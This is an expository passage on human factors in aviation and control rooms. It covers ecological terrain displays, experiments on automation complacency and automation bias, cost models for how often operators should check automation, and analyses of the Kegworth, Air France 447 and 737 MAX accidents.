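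Comans tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, 16 airline pilots had to escape from conflicts with terrain, using both the original terrain display and a version with the required margin added. With the margin, the pilots stayed further from the terrain and complied better with the minimum altitude. In difficult conflicts, they also used the margin to choose which way to turn and when to stop turning.

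When a conflict was easy, however, the pilots used the new display to minimise detours and fuel while just meeting the minimum altitude. They still flew close to a limit, but the limit was now higher. This is a clear safety gain if the designers have set the limit sensibly. It also suggests that pilots treat a displayed limit as a target, much as the critics feared.

The second experiment used a side view that showed the aircraft with the terrain and other traffic ahead. Eight experienced pilots and eight students divided into two groups, one with the original display and one with a version that separated physical limits from rules. Everyone resolved four conflicts that combined terrain and traffic. The new version did not increase clearance from the terrain, and Comans found no clear benefit overall. Flight paths varied less with it, which Comans takes as a sign that people understood the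 limits better, though they might simply have been following the same line.

Comans attributes the weak result mainly to insufficient training, but also to scenarios that did not really call for the new information and to having too few participants. These explanations are reasonable, although they came after the results. The original side view may also have contributed, because it already had a line showing the climb needed to clear the terrain by a set minimum, so the new version added less than in the first experiment. Each person also used only one display, so differences between people could more easily hide a small effect.

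Neither experiment compared these displays with ordinary cockpit instruments, so the experiments don't show how much an ecological display leads pilots to fly closer to the limits. They show only that a visible margin can keep pilots further from the limits in one kind of task.

### When the machine changes

The line on a terrain display depends on a model of the aircraft as well as on its sensors. If damage changes the aircraft and the model isn't updated, the display will show the limits of the undamaged aircraft.

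Suppose the display still shows a climb limit of 8% when damage has reduced it to 3%. The pilot sees the line well above the ridge and expects to clear it by 180 metres. At 100 metres a second, the aircraft flies the first kilometre in ten seconds and gains only 30 metres instead of 80. Even if the pilot notices the shortfall in that time, the aircraft now needs a gradient of 5.4% to reach the height of the top, which is steeper than it can climb.

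The Delft display lets the pilot check the predicted climb limit against two other markers, which van Paassen and colleagues describe. One shows the aircraft's present flight path, and the other shows its total energy rate, which measures how fast it is gaining height and speed together. In a steady climb at full performance, both should line up with the predicted limit. If the energy marker stayed at 3% with the engines at full power, the pilot would know that the predicted limit of 8% was wrong, possibly before the climb had properly begun. But a pilot who is busy avoiding a ridge may not think to compare the markers, particularly if the prediction has always been right before.

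A plant can also stop matching its model without being damaged. If a maintenance crew fits a bypass pipe and nobody updates the display, water will flow along a route the screen does not show. A mass balance would reveal that water is missing, because mass is still conserved, but the drawing could lead the operator to look for it in the wrong pipes.

People tend not to compensate for such omissions. In Baruch Fischhoff's experiments with fault diagrams, people overlooked categories missing from the diagram, and telling them explicitly to consider such categories only partly solved the problem. In a related experiment on management decisions, Smith gave one group a deliberately incomplete decision diagram and another group no diagram. The group with the diagram did worse because its members treated it as complete. Unlike these paper diagrams, a live display responds to the operator's actions,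 which gives the operator more chance to discover the mismatch but perhaps also more reason to trust the display.

Van Paassen and colleagues argue that an aircraft crew can often manage damage without fully diagnosing it. They point to Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that landed safely in 2010 after one of its engines broke up. Crews in such cases reconfigure the aircraft, watch their resources and find somewhere to land. Their training discourages them from diagnosing faults beyond the steps in their documentation. A display of where the aircraft can still go suits this way of working, provided someone or something has corrected the limits it shows.

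Damage can also connect problems that designers have put on separate displays. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that pilots control an aircraft over several time spans at once, from a manoeuvre lasting seconds to a flight lasting hours, and that most ecological displays for vehicles support only one. The terrain display accounts for the few seconds an aircraft needs to pull up into a climb, but not for fuel. A pilot avoiding a ridge does not normally need to think about fuel. If the aircraft is leaking fuel, however, a steep climb over the ridge could use the fuel it needs to reach the runway, and the terrain display would still show the climb as well within limits. Van Paassen and colleagues note that designers have not yet produced an integrated display covering several time spans.

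## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

Operators can catch many errors in a display or an automatic controller by comparing it with other instruments, but only if they keep checking. Psychologists have studied how people stop checking, mostly with simulated flights on desktop computers. The participant does some tasks by hand while automation handles another, and the experimenter counts how many of the automation's mistakes the participant catches.

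### Missed failures and wrong advice

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

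After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. Some of the constant-reliability automation had performed poorly throughout, so people may check less when automation performs consistently, even if it performs badly. When people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. They were evidently able to monitor well, and neglected it only when they had other work.

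Automated advice can also mislead people. Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, where people miss what an aid did not flag, and commission errors, where they follow its wrong advice. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes a test of both in *Automation*, a report to NASA with the same short title as the textbook chapter mentioned earlier.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

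| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while people without it missed almost none. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions.

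The aid still improved the total score, because it was usually right. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people without the aid did better. This is true of the events the aid got wrong, but not of all 100. Which group did better depends on how much harm the mistakes do. The aid gained people about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost them about 6 where it failed. It would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on the events where it failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on the others. In an aircraft or a power station, the difference could easily be far greater than that.

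On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A belief that it was nearly perfect can hardly explain why they relied on it. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). A questionnaire about the aid's reliability would not have revealed this, since people can have a low opinion of an aid and still leave the work to it.

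### Practice, expertise and a second person

In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested 144 students, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid did not announce, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

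However, the experimenters also gave the second person 75 two-digit multiplications to work through, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Someone without this extra work might have been more useful.

The experimenters also tried several instructions. Telling people they must verify the aid's advice did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining omission and commission errors to people beforehand cut commission errors to 2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after the usual instructions, but made no difference to omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the crew study in 2000.

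This partly contradicts the field's main review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Training did not eliminate the bias here, since the trained students still followed over two-fifths of the wrong instructions, but a reduction of a third from a short explanation is worth having. It makes sense that the explanation helped only with commissions, because a wrong message gives people something to check, whereas a missing one gives them no cue to check.

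Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both experts and novices, and that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found both kinds of error among pilots of airline-type aircraft with computer displays ("glass cockpits"). Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, so it may just mean that careful pilots feel more responsible.

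Some people rely on automation much more than others. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Those who scored above the median for "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automated system. They were also worse at tracking a target by hand, so the questionnaire may partly have measured general inattentiveness. Gawron also reviews an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automatic aid the whole time it was failing.

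### How attention leaves the automated task

Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Both begin when an operator has several tasks to do at once. A manual task, such as tracking a target, requires constant action because the target drifts away as soon as the operator stops. The automated task requires almost none while the automation works, so the operator gives it less attention.

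Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences. The automation does its job, and the operator does the manual task a little better with the extra attention. The operator then has no reason to make the next check, and the habit of skipping checks can grow without any decision to adopt it. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the result as a changing interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, which fits the finding that detection in the 1993 experiment deteriorated only after about 20 minutes.

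When the automation fails, the operator may be looking somewhere else, or may look straight at the right gauge and still miss the failure because their mind is on another task. The pedestrians who didn't notice that they were talking to a different person had the same difficulty. An operator who expects the gauge to agree with the automation may take in just enough of the reading to feel that it does.

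Some pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study later "remembered" seeing cues that would have confirmed the automation's message, although the cues had not been there. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the pilots may have noticed at the time that something was missing and filled the gap when they explained their decision afterwards.

The best evidence for the role of attention is that people in the 1993 experiment caught failures well when monitoring was their only task. If people had missed failures only because they trusted the automation, they should have missed them in that condition too. The account implies that a larger or more central gauge may not be enough, because operators can look at it without thinking about the reading.

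### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation can take over a small or large part of a job. A medical system might point out an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or start the treatment itself. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that each increase in this "degree of automation" (DOA) improves routine work but makes failures harder to handle. They call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

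Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published the main evidence in 2014, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Because few experiments reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measured result always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

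| Measure | Studies | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these except the workload result were statistically significant. The trade-off seemed much sharper in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses an action, where the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of the six experiments in this group measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 figure is uncertain. The trade-off may be sharper here because people who still choose each action keep a better grasp of the situation.

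The researchers also checked whether clearer displays of the automated process reduced the trade-off. They found no sign that they did, but had too few studies to rule it out.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would carry over to real control rooms. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so performance on a simple task may predict little about performance on a complex one.

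Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. They reported that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

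- The automation helped crews carry out procedures, and it never failed. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings mattered, and a well-trained operator can know that without knowing what the readings are.
- The crews themselves reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real effect.
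- The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not observe a trade-off.

The first objection is the most serious, because if an aid keeps working while the plant fails, more help from it could well make the fault easier to manage. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The nuclear study shows that more automation need not harm skilled crews when something else goes wrong, but not what they would do if the automation itself misled them. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces.

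### Newer experiments

The evidence on why people are slow to take over from automation is mixed. Griffiths and colleagues found that with a high degree of automation, trust slowed people's return to manual control. Among people who already trusted the automation more than most, each one-point rise above their own usual level of trust went with a response almost ten seconds slower. They also linked fatigue to faster responses in some people. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a 2025 experiment that found neither effect.

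People who were more engaged in the task took over faster, as the attentional account would predict if disengaged people monitor less. But people who reported a higher workload under a high degree of automation were less accurate after taking over. This goes against the common idea that heavy automation harms people by leaving them too little to do.

Earlier results from driving research are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

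Of the older effects, omission and commission errors have the firmest support. Skitka's group found both kinds in each of the student experiments above, and pilots made them too. Experiments clearly support the effect of constant reliability, but researchers dispute how to interpret it. The claim that high trust makes people slow to take over has not held up as well.

### When rare checking is sensible

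Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency, since even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that they checked less often.

The simplest calculation compares the cost of one check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that the automation has failed, L the loss that a check would prevent if it has, and c the cost of checking, including any work the operator neglects meanwhile. A check pays when

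pL > c

Suppose that an undetected failure costs L = 100,000 and a check costs c = 50, in any currency. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 50/100,000, or 1 in 2,000. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, an operator who checks every time spends 50 per check to avoid an expected loss of 10.

Operators usually have to decide how often to check. Suppose that failures occur at a rate of λ an hour, and that each one costs k an hour until the operator finds it. An operator who checks every T hours spends c/T an hour on checks. If failures are rare, each goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

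c/T + λkT/2

If each check costs c, failures occur at rate λ per hour, and an undetected failure loses k per hour, the expected total cost per hour is lowest when the operator checks every T = √(2c/λk) hours. With a check costing 50, a loss of 10,000 an hour and one failure every 10,000 hours, the best interval is ten hours. An operator who checks that often will find a failure five hours late on average, after a loss of 50,000. An investigator who looked only at that failure might well call the operator complacent.

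*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a similar standard to earlier experimental data from a flight simulation. In that task, unlike in the example above, the best pattern of checking was the same at every level of reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

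The objection is weaker against Skitka's first experiment. If the students with the aid had sensibly saved their attention for other work, they should have tracked the target better or found the session easier, but they did neither. However, Skitka does not describe any penalty for missing an event, so the students had little basis for deciding how much checking was worthwhile.

### When the odds change and the display does not

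How much operators should check depends on the chance of failure, which they mostly have to judge from experience. If the system leaves the conditions it was designed for, perhaps because of unexpected ice, the chance of failure could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 without anything changing on the display.

| | Inside the design envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
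| Expected loss from skipping a check | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a check | 50 | 50 |
| Better choice | Skip | Check |

An operator who keeps skipping checks now saves 50 each time, at an expected cost of 1,000. If the hourly failure rate in the other calculation also rises a hundredfold, the best interval between checks falls from ten hours to one. Continuing to check every ten hours would then cost about 505 an hour, compared with 100 for checking hourly.

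Operators who trust automation too much are slow to learn this from experience. Even if the automation has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in each period, the probability of getting through 50 periods without a failure is 0.99^50, or about 60%. An operator's good record with the automation will therefore probably continue for some time after it has stopped being a good guide to the automation's reliability.

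Automation in laboratory experiments usually fails much more often than automation in real use, which gives people a better chance to notice a change in its reliability. In the first experiment of *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants classified ships in groups of eight with the help of an automatic aid. For one group of participants, the aid's accuracy dropped without warning from 90% to 75%, or from at most one mistake in every eight ships to two. An operator whose controller fails once in several thousand hours may never see enough failures to detect even a large change in the failure rate.

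This operator is complacent by the definition given at the start, because they check less than the real risk warrants. But they check a reasonable amount given what they know, so blaming them or urging more vigilance would not address the cause.

The rule pL > c also undervalues checking, because it includes only the loss that a check prevents now. A check also gives the operator evidence about the chance of failure. If an occasional check turns up something odd, the operator can check more often before the automation fails completely. Operators can also check more when they know about something the display doesn't show, such as unusual weather or recent maintenance, even if every reading looks normal.

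## What do cockpit studies and air accidents show?

Airline pilots have a great deal to check, because an airliner's autopilot and autothrottle can each work in many modes. In 2007, a Boeing 757 captain reported a slip with one of these modes to NASA's safety reporting system (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). The aircraft was at 10,000 feet when a controller cleared it for an approach. The first officer selected 6,100 feet and a descent mode called flight level change, which did not enforce altitude limits along the way. The aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet before reaching a point where the limit was 10,000 feet.

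Every instrument was working, but the crew had briefly lost mode awareness, a pilot's knowledge of what the automation is doing and will do next.

### Looking at the mode without taking it in

A pilot reads the current mode from a few capital letters at the top of the main flight display, above the speed, the altitude and the artificial horizon. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how well pilots use these labels in a 2007 study. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator for an hour, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the mode labels only 2.5% of the time, as Sarter (2024) reports in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, and their glances lasted 0.4 seconds on average.

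Three times during the flight, the experimenters displayed a label that made no sense at that point, without changing what the aircraft did. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the false label. Only one pilot noticed that it was wrong, and only once.

Pilots could ignore those labels without consequences, because the aircraft flew on normally. Another test did have consequences. When the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched from a mode called VNAV PTH, which follows the planned vertical path, to VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude. Both modes keep the aircraft level during cruise, but VNAV ALT also keeps it level when it should start to descend.

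According to Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode by then. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong label and done nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. An airliner that covers 8 nautical miles a minute and should lose 1,000 feet every 3 miles will be more than 5,000 feet too high after two minutes of level flight.

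Checking the altitude and speed would not have warned the pilots, since both were correct until the descent should have begun. Pilots mostly watch such readings, which is sensible because they show what the aircraft is actually doing. But when two modes look identical in cruise, pilots can tell them apart only by reading the label and knowing what it means.

Many pilots may lack a mental model of how their automation works. In *What's it doing now?* (2000), Mumaw, then at Boeing, described pilots who had learned a limited set of automation procedures but had no underlying model to reason from. Training covered how to use the automation but seldom why or when, and airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. Mumaw thought learning this way was difficult because the automation gave too little feedback and could seem inconsistent. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, such pilots get plenty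 of practice without the clear feedback they need to build skill. An international review led by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had reached much the same view in 1996. The journalist David Learmount quotes its finding that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what their automation could do.

Pilots also often missed mode changes in other studies, though the figures vary. Sarter describes an experiment by Björklund and colleagues in which 12 professional pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London. The pilots never looked at the label after about 40% of the 418 mode changes. If they didn't look within 20 seconds, they didn't look at all. The 40% seems to be an average for individual pilots (those flying checked 56% of changes and those monitoring 65%), so the share that a whole crew missed was probably smaller. In a NASA study of ten crews flying approaches,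 at least one pilot was looking at the labels about 12% of the time. Approaches involve more mode changes than cruise, and two people can look more often than one.

Eye-tracking also has limits as evidence because, as Mumaw and Billman point out, pilots can look at a display while thinking about something else, and can notice a moving reading in their peripheral vision. The 747 study is stronger than most because it also recorded pilots' actions and tested their knowledge. It did not measure their confidence, so although it shows gaps in attention and understanding, it does not show that pilots thought they could manage by intuition.

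### Following the tunnel

Mode labels are small and abstract, so a picture might keep pilots better informed. Synthetic vision draws the terrain from a database, and designers often add a "highway in the sky", a tunnel of frames that the pilot flies through to follow the route.

Wickens and Amy Alexander reviewed experiments on these displays in 2009 and warned of attentional tunnelling, in which a person attends to one thing for too long and misses others. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 sets of simulator results on how often pilots missed unexpected events, such as a radio tower near the flight path or another aircraft on the runway. Pilots with a highway in the sky missed truly surprising events outside the cockpit 55% of the time, compared with 33% for pilots without one.

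The difference is large, but it comes partly from comparing separate studies with different pilots and events. It is also only indirect evidence for naive realism, because it concerns the guidance tunnel rather than the realism of the terrain behind it. Pilots without the tunnel still missed a third of such events, so they were also vulnerable to surprise.

Expectation mattered at least as much. Pilots missed half of the outside events that were a complete surprise, but only 23% of those that came after an earlier failure in the same experiment. Looking in the right direction did not ensure that pilots noticed events. A head-up display projects flight data onto glass in front of the windscreen, so the pilot can read it while facing forward. But pilots with one missed 36% of outside events, compared with 27% for those without.

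Tunnelling need not involve too much trust. Wickens and colleagues also built a computer model in which the simulated pilot's eyes go to whatever is conspicuous, easy to reach, likely to change or important to the task. The model has no term for trust or confidence, but it predicted four of six observed miss rates to within seven percentage points. This is only suggestive, because the researchers chose how strongly the tunnel would attract attention by setting its importance high. Still, a pilot who misses an aircraft on the runway may be busy flying through the frames. Wickens's *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005) lists compelling three-dimensional displays among several causes of tunnelling, along with head-up displays, complacency and the work of dealing with a fault.

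The same kind of picture can also help pilots avoid a crash. In 2003, Jarvis Arthur and colleagues at NASA reported an experiment in which 16 pilots flew simulated approaches and departures among mountains in cloud. On the last run, the experimenters altered the guidance so that it led into the terrain. All 12 pilots with synthetic vision noticed and avoided the mountain, while all four with conventional displays hit it despite having a terrain warning system. Four pilots is a very small group, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it is evidence against the idea that a lifelike display makes people follow guidance blindly.

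The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Because the mountain was in the database, the display drew it where the pilots were already looking. The pilots had to look up to see an aircraft on the runway, which was not in the database. A realistic display seems to help most with hazards its designers included and may make others easier to miss.

A wide synthetic horizon could also help pilots recover from unusual attitudes, in which the aircraft is banked or pitched far from normal. Mumaw and Billman list several accidents in which crews lost track of a large bank angle, including Flash Airlines 604 and Kenya Airways 507. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the US government and industry, studied 18 events of this general type and recommended displays that imitate a clear day outside. The argument for these displays is based partly on how people orient themselves by the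 horizon, so it does not depend on pilots trusting the picture more. But the benefit may shrink when pilots are busiest. When 16 commercial pilots flew simulated approaches in cloud, synthetic vision helped them hold their path, but it helped less under a high workload than under a low one.

### Kegworth: the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 as it climbed through 28,000 feet on its way from London to Belfast. The aircraft shook and smoke entered the cockpit. The crew believed the right engine had failed, throttled it back and later shut it down. They diverted to East Midlands Airport on the damaged engine. It lost power on the final approach, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

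The instruments had shown which engine was faulty. The left engine's readings fluctuated, and its vibration indicator went to the top of the scale. But the indicator was a small dial with no alarm, and many pilots had learned on older aircraft that vibration gauges were unreliable. Neither pilot remembered seeing a high vibration reading.

The commander relied on a different cue, smoke that seemed to be coming forward from the passenger cabin. He understood that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. This reasoning would have been reasonable on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of that air. When asked which engine was in trouble, the first officer began to say the left and then said the right.

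The mistake was very hard to detect because the shaking stopped as soon as the crew reduced thrust on the right engine, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-400*. Just before that, they had disconnected the autothrottle, which had been commanding climb power from the damaged left engine. Without it, the left engine settled at a lower power and stopped surging, so reducing thrust on the right engine appeared to have solved the problem.

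Bayes' rule shows how persuasive that could be. Suppose that the crew were 60% sure the right engine was at fault. They would expect the shaking to stop with a probability of 95% if they were right and only 5% if they were wrong. When it stopped, their confidence should have risen to

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05) ≈ 97%

Now suppose they had known that disconnecting the autothrottle could also reduce the shaking from a damaged left engine, so that the shaking had a 50% chance of stopping even if they were wrong. The same observation would have raised their confidence only to 74%, low enough that checking the gauges again would have seemed worthwhile. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a gap in a mental model can make a coincidence look like proof.

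The commander began to review what had happened, but radio calls and preparations for the diversion interrupted him. Some passengers had seen flames from the left engine and then heard him announce trouble with the right one, but nobody told the pilots.

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400* (1990) found that the combination of vibration, noise, shuddering and a smell of fire was outside the crew's training and experience. It separately recommended a signal to draw attention to the vibration indicator when it reached its maximum, and the involvement of line pilots, who fly ordinary services, in evaluating displays. The vibration reading was accurate but inconspicuous, and the crew had a ready explanation that did not depend on it. The report did not identify excessive ease or realism as a fault.

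### Air France 447: a warning that stopped too soon

Twenty years later, the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 received briefly false readings and then misleading guidance. On 1 June 2009, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots were in charge. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the sea within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

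The French accident investigation agency BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) begins the chain of causes with the false airspeed readings and the pilot's inputs after the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, so for most of the descent the crew had correct figures for altitude, pitch and rate of descent. They had no reading for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, which determines whether the wing stalls.

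With the wings level and little vertical wind, a pilot could in principle work it out roughly:

angle of attack = pitch − angle of the flight path

If the nose is 15° above the horizon and the aircraft is moving along a path 30° below it, the angle of attack is 15 − (−30) = 45°, far beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing works properly. The crew could see that the nose was up and the altitude was falling fast, which ought to suggest a stall. But they would have had to combine these readings in the dark, amid alarms, with good reason to distrust their instruments.

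The aircraft also had a stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The warning later fell silent because the computers treated angle-of-attack data as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, as the magazine Aviation Safety explains. That silence could mislead pilots about the stall. Designers can hardly have expected an airliner to fly as slowly as this one did.

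| Pilot's action | Measured speed | Stall warning | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the nose up | Below 60 knots | Silent | Deeply stalled |
| Lowers the nose | Rises above 60 knots | Sounds | Stalled, but moving towards recovery |

When the pilot correctly pushed the stick forward, the warning returned, and when he pulled back again, it stopped. Anyone who took the silence to mean improvement would have kept the aircraft stalled. The rule "no warning means no stall" had held on every ordinary flight, much as a high water level at Three Mile Island had normally meant there was enough water.

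The flight director, which draws crossbars on the main display to show the pilot how to steer, added to the confusion. The bars disappeared after the autopilot disconnected but came back several times, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012). The title overstates what can be known. The pilot's inputs sometimes matched the bars, but no recording shows where he was looking, and he had begun pulling back before the bars could have indicated a climb.

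According to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that the co-pilots never understood they were in a stall. The pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he remarked on its speed during the descent. He and his colleague had trained for stalls mainly at low altitude and had little practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude. AVweb adds that their training met the regulations, and that the European regulator had known about ice in the probes and chosen not to require new ones. The blocked probes were therefore an anticipated fault, but nobody had prepared the crew for the sequence that followed.

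### The 737 MAX: a function pilots did not know about

Boeing 737 MAX pilots' mental model of the aircraft lacked an entire function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s and left it out of the pilots' manual. MCAS originally relied on a single sensor at a time.

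An angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and another did the same on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Each time, the flight control software pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The false reading also set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, and a stall warning that shook the control column. The aircraft was nowhere near a stall when the warning began. The Lion Air crew could infer that their instruments disagreed and that something was moving the stabiliser, but they could not tell from the display that one bad sensor had caused both problems or that software was responding to it.

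Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat unwanted movement by MCAS as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. But a runaway is usually pictured as continuous movement, while MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilot pressed the trim switch on the control column, and started again about five seconds after the pilot let go. Pulling the column back, which stopped such movement on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

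A pilot who only partly reversed each MCAS activation could also let the error build up without noticing. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot moves it back by 2. After five activations, it is 2.5 degrees too far nose-down, although the pilot has responded every time. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. After he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, the uncorrected movement accumulated.

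*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, examined how Boeing had tested its assumption. In the simulator, Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the sensor failure that would cause the movement. Its test pilots therefore did not experience the shaking column and the other alerts. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the combination of movement and alerts did not prompt the accident pilots to carry out the right procedure immediately.

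The crashes are thus unusually good evidence that the designers held a mistaken belief about intuition. They expected a line pilot to recognise the fault at once and respond from habit. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, spoke of a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews faced. He added that the agency's report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor and completed the flight. By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the fault and the remedy. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand, and they switched the motor back on. Giving pilots a name and a procedure for a fault may therefore not be enough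 if the procedure is hard to carry out.

### Were the pilots complacent?

Commentators often blame accidents like these on complacency. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that the word may only rename what it is meant to explain. An investigator who knows how a flight ended can see which reading mattered and that the crew missed it. If that is the only evidence of their complacency, calling them complacent doesn't explain why they missed it. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues replied that researchers can measure complacency without relying on accidents, through experiments that compare how often people check automation under different conditions. Both points seem right. The laboratory effect is real, but an investigator needs separate evidence that it occurred in a particular cockpit.

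Kegworth is a poor example of complacency, which means checking automation too little. The crew were fully occupied with an emergency, and they misdiagnosed an engine, not an automated system. If anything, they trusted the vibration gauge too little, because older gauges had been poor.

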